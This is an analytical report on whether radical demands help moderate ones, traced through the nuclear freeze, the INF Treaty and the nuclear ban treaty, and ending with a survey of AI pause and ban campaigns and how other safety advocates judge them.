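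Peterson (2011) is more sceptical in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* He writes that the build-up "continued unabated" and that the movement had lost its potency before Reagan's re-election campaign. He also stresses that as early as 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. Other historians go further and present Reagan as an abolitionist whose own convictions drove his policy.

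Reagan had held his convictions for decades, so they can't explain why he changed his language in the spring of 1982, but they do help explain his later behaviour. In January 1984 he made a conciliatory speech about a world without nuclear weapons, against the advice of his officials, and in 1986 he welcomed Gorbachev's plan to abolish them. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had to tell his staff to work on the idea, which many of them opposed.

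### Did "Star Wars" stop the freeze?

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield, which critics called "Star Wars". He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which sounded more ambitious than a freeze.

Maar argues that SDI took the movement's momentum. He found that the physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 recommending such technology as an effective reply to freeze supporters. The letter shows how an adviser promoted the idea, but not that Reagan chose it for that reason. Santese thinks it plausible that Reagan was trying to co-opt the movement. She explains that the movement struggled to respond because a research project was much harder to organise against than a missile that activists could show people was about to be deployed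 near them.

The speech didn't weaken support for the freeze right away. Six weeks later the House passed its freeze resolution by 129 votes, after rejecting one by two votes the year before. Support fell later, and other events contributed. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow harder to defend. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze that September and afterwards polled on SDI.

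Public fear of nuclear war outlasted the freeze campaign. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, remembered that fear as "a huge vulnerability" in 1984. Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister that September, after Mondale had criticised him for avoiding summits. He could reassure frightened voters without agreeing to anything the freeze campaign had asked for. In 1963, by contrast, SANE had at least won a ban on the atmospheric tests that spread fallout.

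### The missiles in Europe

In December 1979 the NATO allies agreed to base several hundred American cruise and Pershing II missiles in five European countries, in response to the new Soviet SS-20 missiles, and to offer Moscow talks on limiting both. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn, London, Paris, Rome and Amsterdam in 1981 and 1982. Many wanted more than the American campaign did. CND still called on Britain to give up its nuclear weapons even if no other country did, and its membership grew from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985.

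Reagan's memoirs contain the closest thing so far to direct evidence that officials made a moderate offer because they feared a radical demand. In a passage quoted in Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, Reagan wrote that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early talks partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in Europe. NATO had already promised talks, so these protests could have influenced only their timing and content.

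On 18 November 1981 Reagan announced the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Edwin Meese, one of his closest advisers, recalled that the offer was "useful in defusing to some extent the antinuclear sentiment". On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to the activist Mary Kaldor that the government had taken the idea from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

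Several officials had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the purpose was to make sure the talks failed and "the deployments would go ahead". Others denied this, but the negotiators had no fallback position. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, at first disliked the plan because he feared the Soviet Union might accept it. At this stage the zero option was pure co-optation, in which officials used a movement's slogan to help install the missiles it opposed.

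Allied governments then pressed for a more serious offer. Shultz warned Reagan at the end of 1982 that they could not withstand the political pressure unless Washington took reasonable positions, and by March 1983 Reagan was offering equal numbers of missiles on both sides instead of none. The Soviet Union refused that too. The first missiles reached Britain and West Germany in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. The Dutch government, unsure of support in parliament, put off its decision on deployment until 1985.

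### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty?

Moscow had insisted that any deal on the European missiles come with limits on SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition, telling his colleagues that this was "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". In December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty went beyond the original zero option because it also covered shorter-range missiles.

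The treaty went through because Reagan's government could not easily abandon its own proposal. Shultz thought that a reversal "would be political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had accepted the zero option only because she hoped the Soviet Union never would. Officials had adopted the offer to calm protesters but ended up committed to something they didn't want, the reverse of what usually happens in co-optation.

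Those who credit military strength can reasonably point out that the Soviet Union rejected the zero option before the American missiles were deployed and accepted it afterward. If the protesters had kept the missiles out, Moscow would have had less reason to destroy its SS-20s. But the missiles had been in place for more than three years before Gorbachev accepted, and former Soviet leaders deny that American military power intimidated them.

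Gorbachev's decision to accept the treaty seems to have mattered most, because his predecessors had turned down essentially the same bargain. The movement had some influence in Moscow too, since antinuclear activists had advised him to separate the missiles from SDI and he cited public opinion himself. In Washington, its main contribution was getting the zero option proposed in 1981. Reagan was a willing partner because he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. He stood by the treaty when the Conservative Caucus, an American pressure group, called it appeasement and the Republican leader in the Senate accused him of forcing it on the allies.

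### Would a militant wing have won more?

Martin thinks the American campaign was too polite. He argues that its lack of a militant wing "encouraged co-optation" and left nobody to frighten politicians into making concessions to the moderates. The campaign's leaders had chosen to avoid militancy. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed the California referendum, advised them to "scrap the 1960s retreads". Newspapers praised the Central Park marchers for their good manners.

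The European movement offers a partial comparison, because it did include people who broke the law. In September 1981, 36 women marched from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an airbase in southern England where the government planned to station 96 cruise missiles, and set up a camp. In March 1982, 250 women blockaded the base and police arrested 34 of them. That December, 30,000 women linked arms around its nine-mile fence, but the missiles were still deployed there.

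European protest worried Washington more than the American freeze campaign did in 1981. However, American officials mostly recalled crowds, parliaments and nervous allied governments, and none of those Wittner quotes mentions the blockades. European governments could also veto deployment by refusing to host the missiles, a power American protesters lacked. The zero option was already public before the first Greenham blockade.

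The United States also had some militants. In September 1980 eight religious activists entered a General Electric factory in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of missiles. They were not part of the freeze campaign, and no official quoted by Maar or Santese cites them as a reason for any concession.

Martin's argument about the campaign's dependence on Congress is stronger. The campaign had no plan to pressure members who voted for both the freeze and the MX missile, so they faced few consequences. Lawful pressure might have been enough, though. Activists in California complained that the campaign there had spent about $2 million on advertising instead of building a network that could produce 100 letters to a congressman at short notice.

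A more radical demand would probably have lost votes. The California measure originally included a passage about moving money from nuclear weapons to social programmes, but Willens removed it after polls suggested that it could lose the support of almost 10 per cent of voters. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48.

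## Has the nuclear ban treaty made smaller disarmament steps easier or harder?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has probably made little difference to what nuclear-armed states will accept. Limited agreements have fared badly since 122 states voted for the treaty in 2017, but diplomats mostly blame disputes over Ukraine and Iran and rivalry among the United States, Russia and China. The treaty had clearer effects on efforts to help people harmed by nuclear tests and on American allies, several of which moved towards it for a few years and then backed away.

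In the TPNW campaign, unlike those of CND and the freeze, governments took up the demand for a total ban and wrote it into international law. The radicals are mostly diplomats, so any effect they have had on moderates has come from their demand rather than from disruptive tactics.

### Why did non-nuclear states turn to a ban?

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for the promise of disarmament negotiations. Members review progress every five years, and in 2010 they agreed on 64 actions. Many non-nuclear governments soon concluded that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) were not keeping their side of this bargain. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests had not entered into force, talks on ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons had not started, and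 all five powers were modernising their arsenals.

The 2010 agreement also mentioned the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria built on that passage by holding three conferences in 2013 and 2014 about what a nuclear explosion does to people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, argued for a prohibition like the ones on landmines and cluster munitions. The biggest military powers had stayed out of those treaties, but supporters believed the bans had made the weapons harder to justify. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiating a ban.

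Members of the TPNW may not develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land. A nuclear-armed state can either join first and then dismantle its arsenal under an agreed plan, or dismantle it first and then join (Snyder 2026, *After Five Years, What Impact Has the Nuclear Ban Treaty Had*).

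By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together just over half of the UN's members. The number of parties was about 60 per cent of the number of states that voted for the text in 2017. No NATO member has joined.

### The moderates beside the treaty

The main alternative to a ban is the step-by-step approach, which American allies and the nuclear powers say they support. Its advocates want a series of partial measures, such as bringing the 1996 test ban treaty into force, ending production of weapons material and cutting arsenals further, and they would take each step when security conditions allow. Ban advocates object that conditions never seem to allow the next step.

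The Stockholm Initiative is a more active group of moderates. Sweden launched it in June 2019 with 15 other non-nuclear countries, including Germany, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands. In 2020 the group proposed 22 "stepping stones", such as extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, and being more open about arsenals. New Zealand and Kazakhstan belong to both the initiative and the TPNW, so a country can evidently want abolition and still work for partial measures.

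Other moderates focus on how states might use the weapons. Risk reduction measures, such as hotlines, notice of missile launches and contact between armed forces, make war by accident or misunderstanding less likely. No first use is a promise not to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. China makes that promise, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France do not.

### The case that the treaty does harm

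On the day of the vote in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty. They said it ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary and would create more divisions. In October 2018 all five nuclear powers said jointly that the TPNW contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. Two years later, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it to say they had made "a strategic error".

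These governments had an interest in blaming the treaty for divisions that their own policies had helped cause, but some independent analysts shared part of their worry. Adam Mount and Richard Nephew warned in 2017, before the text was final, that a badly drafted ban could damage the NPT. A country under suspicion might leave the NPT and its inspections, then claim to support disarmament by joining the new treaty. This hasn't happened. The TPNW's members must keep the inspection agreements they already have, and the NPT still had 191 parties in May 2026.

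Allied governments became defensive. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against starting negotiations and to stay away if the talks went ahead. The Netherlands was the only ally to take part, after its parliament pressed the government to attend, and it cast the sole vote against the final text. Sweden voted for the treaty but announced in July 2019 that it would not sign for the time being.

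Votes on Japan's annual General Assembly resolution on nuclear disarmament show the division. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, drafts the resolution to bridge the two sides. In 2016, before the ban, 167 states voted for it. In 2017 Japan left out the new treaty and softened some of the wording on disarmament. Several leading ban supporters abstained, and the vote in favour fell to 156. On 3 December 2026 the assembly adopted that year's version by 148 votes to 6 with 23 abstentions, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026).

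The 2017 drop in votes for Japan's resolution is the best sign that the ban hurt a moderate measure. The ban put Japan in an awkward position, and Japan lost votes from the ban's supporters by trying not to offend Washington. But the resolution is non-binding and still passes easily every year, so the damage was to Japan's standing as a mediator. The later decline in votes is harder to interpret because the resolution's text changes from year to year and other disputes affect the vote.

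### The case that it helps

Snyder credits the treaty with closing a legal gap, because nuclear weapons had been the only weapons of mass destruction without a general prohibition. She also argues that it changed what governments talk about. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the treaty's members condemned "any and all nuclear threats". That November the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes several nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Xi Jinping, China's president, and Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, used similar language.

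The order of events fits her argument, but Russia had been making nuclear threats since February 2022, which gave China, India and Germany reasons to object regardless of the ban treaty. To show that the treaty made the difference, someone would need to trace the wording from the Vienna meeting into the G20 drafts.

Attendance by allied governments is better evidence that the treaty once had some influence. Countries that haven't joined may attend its meetings as observers, and four NATO members, Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, did so in 2022. All but Norway host American nuclear bombs. The four governments made clear that they did not plan to join, but they considered the treaty respectable enough to discuss in public. This gave an opening to moderates who wanted the allies to push Washington towards smaller steps.

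NATO members did not keep observing the treaty's meetings. Germany and Norway stayed away from the third meeting in March 2025. No NATO member attended the review conference in late 2026, and neither did Japan, as reported in Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made European governments more anxious to keep American protection, and Finland and Sweden, which had observed in 2022, had since joined NATO.

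The third claim is that a demand for abolition makes limited steps easier to concede. If so, nuclear powers facing the ban should have offered some of what moderates were asking for. The NPT conferences are the obvious place to look for such offers, because the same five nuclear powers face the same critics there every few years.

### The NPT conferences before and after 2017

| Review conference | Status of the ban | Agreed outcome? | Dispute that prevented agreement |
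|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A campaign demand with little official support | Yes, with 64 actions | None |
| 2015 | Humanitarian conferences held, no negotiations yet | No | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | In force for 19 months | No | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | In force for five years | No | Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it |

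The run of failures began two years before the TPNW existed. Earlier conferences had also failed, including the one in 2005, but Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed in a row. Even if the campaign for a ban had already soured relations by 2015, the United States blocked agreement that year over the Middle East proposal, which had been in dispute since the 1990s.

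The 2022 NPT review conference is evidence against the idea that supporters of a total ban block compromises. Russia alone blocked agreement, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The TPNW's members, who make up a large share of the NPT's membership, were ready to accept a final document that fell far short of what they wanted.

The 2026 conference, held in New York in April and May, is the best-documented test. The final document shrank from 13 pages in its first draft to eight in its fifth and last (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Later drafts dropped criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, as well as references to no first use, a successor to New START, a halt in producing weapons material, and stronger legal promises not to attack non-nuclear states (United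 Nations, 2026, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). One deleted passage had called on nuclear states to declare that they "will not be the first to use nuclear weapons" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*).

Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear powers in the NPT worked together "methodically" to remove specific commitments, Flatoff and Kimball write. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, they would not accept even a commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which it said could help future arms control discussions.

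Yet the final draft still mentioned the TPNW. The governments that had once called the ban a threat to the NPT could apparently live with that, and the American delegate said he had been prepared to accept the draft. They refused the moderate steps. Mentioning a treaty they haven't joined requires nothing of them, whereas a no-first-use pledge would affect military plans and alliances. If fear of the ban had made smaller measures more acceptable, we would expect these governments to have resisted the mention and accepted the moderate steps.

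One moderate measure, support for the 1996 test ban, survived. The United States tried to remove it, but the large majority of states, which back that treaty, kept it in. Many of those states also support the TPNW, so absolutists and moderates voted the same way on this point. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, nearly all of which support the TPNW, complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and the nuclear powers too little.

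None of this led to an agreement. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the conference had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process, which did not concern Iran, as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and it failed too.

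*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the outcome in each of 2015, 2022 and 2026 to deadlock over a single regional issue. Chatham House considers 2026 different because the disagreements involved all five nuclear powers. Both can be right, since Iran prevented agreement on a text that the five powers had already weakened. In the UN's account of the closing speeches, the American, British, Russian and Chinese delegates blamed one another, Iran or the state of international security, and none blamed the ban treaty.

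### The January 2022 statement on nuclear war

On 3 January 2022 the five nuclear powers jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used those words during the freeze campaign, and he and Gorbachev adopted them together in 1985. Moderate states had wanted all five powers to repeat them, so a limited measure succeeded less than a year after the TPNW came into force.

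The timing suggests a link to the NPT. A review conference had been due to open the next day before the pandemic postponed it, and the five powers needed some progress to report. Pressure from ban supporters may have been one reason they felt that need. But Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had already repeated the sentence at their summit in June 2021, which made it much easier for the others to agree.

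The statement also did not require any government to remove a warhead or change a plan. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The 2026 draft kept the sentence but dropped more concrete measures. If the ban treaty helped to produce the statement, it won moderates a concession in words only, much as the freeze did in 1982, and this time no arms talks followed.

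### The American initiative on the disarmament environment

In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new set of talks called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. More than 40 countries attended the first full meeting, in Washington in July 2019, and discussed which security problems lead states to keep nuclear weapons and what might solve them. American officials presented the talks as a more realistic path than either the TPNW or the older focus on warhead numbers.

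The initiative may have been a concession prompted by the ban. It appeared within a year of the vote, its sponsors contrasted it with the ban, and it gave allied governments something to support when voters asked why they had refused to sign. But it looks more like co-optation than a gain for moderates. The United States offered no reductions, and many non-nuclear governments feared that Washington was replacing its duty to negotiate with a duty to wait for better conditions. Advocates of step-by-step disarmament also had reason to be wary, because Washington was moving away from their approach too.

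### New START and the loss of limits

The TPNW almost certainly did not cause the five-year extension of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. The United States and Russia extended the treaty twelve days after the TPNW came into force on 22 January 2021, and the Stockholm Initiative had asked for this extension. But Biden had promised it during his election campaign, he had taken office on 20 January, and New START would otherwise have expired on 5 February.

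The treaty's end had equally little to do with the ban. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia later offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the treaty lapsed in February 2026 without a successor. According to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, noted that this left American and Russian strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

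China's nuclear expansion made a replacement harder. Independent estimates put its arsenal at under 300 warheads in 2017 and around 600 by 2025. The United States now wants any new talks to include China, while Chinese officials say the two countries with the largest arsenals should reduce theirs first. At the 2026 conference Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for disarmament, said China had "no interest" in the multilateral talks Washington had proposed.

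The ban probably did not contribute indirectly to the breakdown of arms control by persuading nuclear powers that disarmament talks were a waste of time. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it and that China was not bound by it. Russia cited Ukraine as its reason for suspending New START. China resists limits because it has far fewer warheads than its rivals. All three would have had these reasons without the TPNW, and the states abandoning agreements had not joined it.

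The same problem affects claims that the treaty helped. Russia's threats drew more attention to nuclear danger than any conference could, so some of the condemnation that Snyder attributes to the TPNW would have happened anyway. To isolate the treaty's effect, we would need a nuclear power that faced strong pressure from the treaty while its own security stayed the same. None has been in that position since 2017.

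### Can governments turn the public against the ban?

Public opinion matters most in democracies that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether official criticism of the treaty could change public opinion. Its survey experiment used a national sample of 1,219 Americans, most of whom favoured eliminating nuclear weapons. It compared the effects of elite cues, which were the negative arguments the American government had been making about the treaty, with those of group cues, which tell people that others oppose something and so put social pressure on them to agree.

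Both kinds of message increased opposition to the treaty. The government's arguments increased it most, particularly its objections about security and institutions. But none of the messages had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves.

Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the data and reproduced the main result. They found no coding errors that would undermine it, and it held when they measured party identity differently. They also found that women's support for the treaty responded more to arguments about security, and men's more to arguments about institutions. This finding is less certain because dividing 1,219 people by both message and gender leaves fairly small groups.

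An earlier survey by the same team had a different result in Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) questioned 1,333 people for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*. About 75 per cent wanted the prime minister to sign the TPNW and parliament to ratify it, 17.7 per cent were opposed, and 7.3 per cent were undecided. A majority of every demographic group was in favour. An experiment within the survey found that neither the government's policy arguments nor social pressure turned the public against the treaty. The difference from the American result is plausible, since the Japanese have grown up hearing survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki argue for abolition.

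In early 2025 ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, asked 2,000 people whether Japan should join the treaty, and about half agreed. That is lower than the 75 per cent in the earlier survey, but opinion had not necessarily shifted, because the question was worded differently and people could also answer "neither agree nor disagree".

Baron and colleagues concluded that the Japanese government would not be able to hide from the treaty, but so far it has. Japan did not attend the treaty's March 2025 meeting even as an observer, although the decision drew strong criticism from the public and from survivors, according to APLN's *Hibakusha's Call*. Voters can favour a treaty by a wide margin without basing their vote on it, which limits how much campaigners can achieve with favourable polls.

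The American result is mildly reassuring for the moderates. Official attacks on the TPNW did not make people much more favourable towards nuclear weapons. If they had, the ban would have helped opponents of every smaller step. But these experiments measured support for the ban, not for a smaller step such as no first use, so they don't directly test for a flank effect.

### Why a ban without nuclear members gives little leverage

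In the bargaining model, a demand for a ban gives moderates leverage only if the ban might happen. The TPNW binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has come close to joining. The protesters of 1981 had more leverage because European governments could have refused to accept the new American missiles.

Limited steps also have drawbacks that the ban does not reduce. Biden had favoured narrowing the purposes for which America might use nuclear weapons, but his administration's 2022 review rejected no first use as carrying "an unacceptable level of risk". Allied governments had lobbied against the change because they feared it would weaken their protection. Most of them had also rejected the TPNW, but that did not make them more willing to accept this smaller step.

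The ban had a chance of success among the NATO allies. If the Netherlands, Germany or Belgium had joined, that country would have had to send American bombs home, and NATO would have faced a crisis. The 2016 American paper shows that officials took this possibility seriously. They could make it less likely by offering disarmament steps that would satisfy allied voters or by pressing allied governments. Pressing the governments was easier, and it worked. Macmillan had made a similar choice against CND in 1958.

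Sweden comes closest to being an exception. Its government had voted for the treaty, and many of the government's supporters wanted it to sign. It launched the Stockholm Initiative one month before announcing that it would not sign. The timing suggests that a government under pressure to accept an absolutist demand pursued a moderate one instead, which would be a positive flank effect. But the initiative might equally have been meant to soften the refusal. Sweden also had a reason to act because the INF Treaty was due to end that summer, and no published document settles which motive mattered most.

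Supporters of the ban can answer that it was never meant to provide leverage over current governments. In *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament*, Herzog (2026) argues that the TPNW combines a campaign to stigmatise nuclear weapons with institutions that could manage disarmament later. In his view, critics who complain that it hasn't eliminated any warheads are judging it by the standards of the system it is meant to change. This is a reasonable description of the design, but it makes the treaty very hard to evaluate, because supporters can excuse any lack of results by saying the treaty needs more time. A fairer test would be whether the stigma is growing among allies and investors, where it could be expected first.

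The signs among allies are poor. Snyder reports that banks, pension funds and other institutions with at least $4.7 trillion in assets refuse to finance companies involved in making nuclear weapons. The treaty may have influenced some of those policies. But governments are increasing their orders from these companies, so having fewer investors is unlikely to stop production.

### What influence remains

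The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, and 46 other countries attended as observers, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties called nuclear deterrence a fallacy and promised both to keep stigmatising the possession of nuclear weapons and to talk to the states that have them. The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said that he and his colleagues had always kept up that dialogue and that the treaty's norms were already affecting nuclear-armed states (ABC Color, *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias*, 2026).

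The treaty's parties also called for measures short of abolition. They asked the nuclear powers to keep human beings in control of their weapons and warned about the use of artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems. The first draft at the NPT conference in May had included a reference to human control, but later drafts dropped it, so supporters of a total ban were pressing for a moderate measure that the more moderate forum had abandoned. The most important step on this subject, however, came from outside the ban treaty. In November 2024 Biden and Xi, whose countries had not joined it, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

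Of the limited disarmament measures, help for people harmed by nuclear explosions owes the most to the TPNW. Governments had few chances to discuss it together before the treaty made it an obligation. In 2023 Kiribati and Kazakhstan, two treaty members where nuclear weapons had been tested, proposed a General Assembly resolution encouraging all states to assist victims and restore contaminated land. It passed by 171 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and more than twice as many countries voted for it as have joined the treaty. France, Britain, Russia and North Korea voted against.

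This is agenda-setting, and it worked because countries could support the measure without giving up a weapon or an ally. At the 2026 conference the parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with offers of help. They postponed creating a trust fund, so the programme depends on what governments and charities choose to give.

Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, said that the conference had also influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France expanded its compensation law during the conference. She said both governments knew that the issue was central to the meeting. The timing suggests a link, but British veterans have campaigned for decades and France has had a compensation law since 2010. If British or French officials wrote that they wanted to act in time for the conference, that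 would show that the treaty, which neither country will sign, had helped to win a smaller measure.

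## What do AI pause and ban campaigns demand, and how do other safety advocates judge them?

AI campaigners disagree about what to stop as well as how to stop it. Some would halt only a technology that doesn't exist yet, while others would delete models that millions of people already use. Opponents of nuclear weapons also disagreed about methods, but they agreed on what they wanted to eliminate.

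### From audits to a permanent ban

The mildest proposals let AI development continue under supervision. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only very large or expensive models. Their developers would have had to disclose their safety plans, undergo a yearly outside audit, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause, with a government moratorium if laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. It also called for outside audits, legal liability for harm and official tracking of large computing facilities. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

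PauseAI, an international protest group, wants a pause with no fixed end. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty, signed by every UN member, that would allow training above GPT-4's level only if the result was guaranteed to be safe. The limit would cover any model that had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to outperform GPT-4. The pause would become permanent if nobody learned to make such systems safe. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems.

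In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went from asking for a pause to asking for a prohibition on superintelligence, and signatories disagreed about whether this was a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Bloomberg also used the word "ban" in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Both readings are possible, because the prohibition would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

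Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, they claim that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. If they are right, a ban in one country would be useless. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty, based on MIRI's research, under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research, possibly for decades.

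Stop AI goes furthest. It wants governments to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that exist to build them and never allow such models again. It would also ban all AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video, and limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² operations, a ten-trillionth of PauseAI's limit. Stop AI compares this limit to the power of IBM's Watson computer, but that confuses total operations with operations per second. At the 80 trillion operations a second that Stop AI cites, Watson would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second.

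| Campaign | What would stop | When it could resume | Radical in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audit laws, such as Senate Bill 1047 | Nothing, unless a developer broke the rules | Not applicable | Neither demands nor tactics |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Demands, mildly |
| PauseAI, 2024 | The same training, worldwide | When safety is guaranteed and the systems are under democratic control | Demands only |
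| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Demands only |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Large training runs and some research, worldwide | No date, possibly after decades | Demands only |
| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI, including existing models | Never | Demands and tactics |

The order depends partly on what counts as absolute. The 2025 statement uses a stronger word than PauseAI, but it would not interrupt any product companies sell today. PauseAI's 2024 limits would have stopped the next generation of models at once. PauseAI also supports partial measures that would slow development, such as legal liability for AI developers and a ban on training with copyrighted material.

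Stop AI is the only group in the table with radical tactics. Its members barricade company entrances and block roads, though it promises never to use violence. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

### Why campaigners ask for so much

Many campaigners ask for a ban because they think the danger requires one. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares observes that both MIRI and the incrementalists, who prefer gradual reform, sincerely hold their positions and don't want to adjust them for publicity. Each side also thinks its message works better. Incrementalists expect a cautious tone to keep universities, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to a blunt warning.

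Some people in national security took the book seriously. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, quotes Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the White House National Security Council, who calls the book "a serious book in every respect". Authors choose which endorsements to print, and praising a book does not commit anyone to supporting the treaty it proposes. But the endorsements are some evidence against the idea that talk of extinction always makes people stop listening.

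Campaigners also want to widen the range of policies that officials can discuss. After the defeat of Senate Bill 1047, some concluded that moderation had gained them nothing, because the leading companies had fought a mild bill as if it were a severe one. A supporter of the pause argued in 2026 that activists should make a pause politically plausible even if governments choose something else. The bill's defeat shows that mild demands can meet strong opposition, but it does not show that a bolder demand would have weakened that opposition.

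There is better evidence that campaigners can get politicians to notice AI. A PauseAI Australia volunteer recalled a politician's aide telling him that no constituent had ever raised the subject. Another volunteer, a maths teacher with no political connections, has got meetings with politicians by writing to them. But a volunteer asking for audits would also have raised the subject, so this doesn't show that the demand for a pause helped.

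Demands for a pause may also give moderates smaller measures to settle for. PauseAI wants governments to develop the ability to pause AI before they need it, which it calls building a "pause button". To enforce a pause, governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers. A government that rejected the pause could still adopt those measures, and some of them resemble the audit laws that moderates want.

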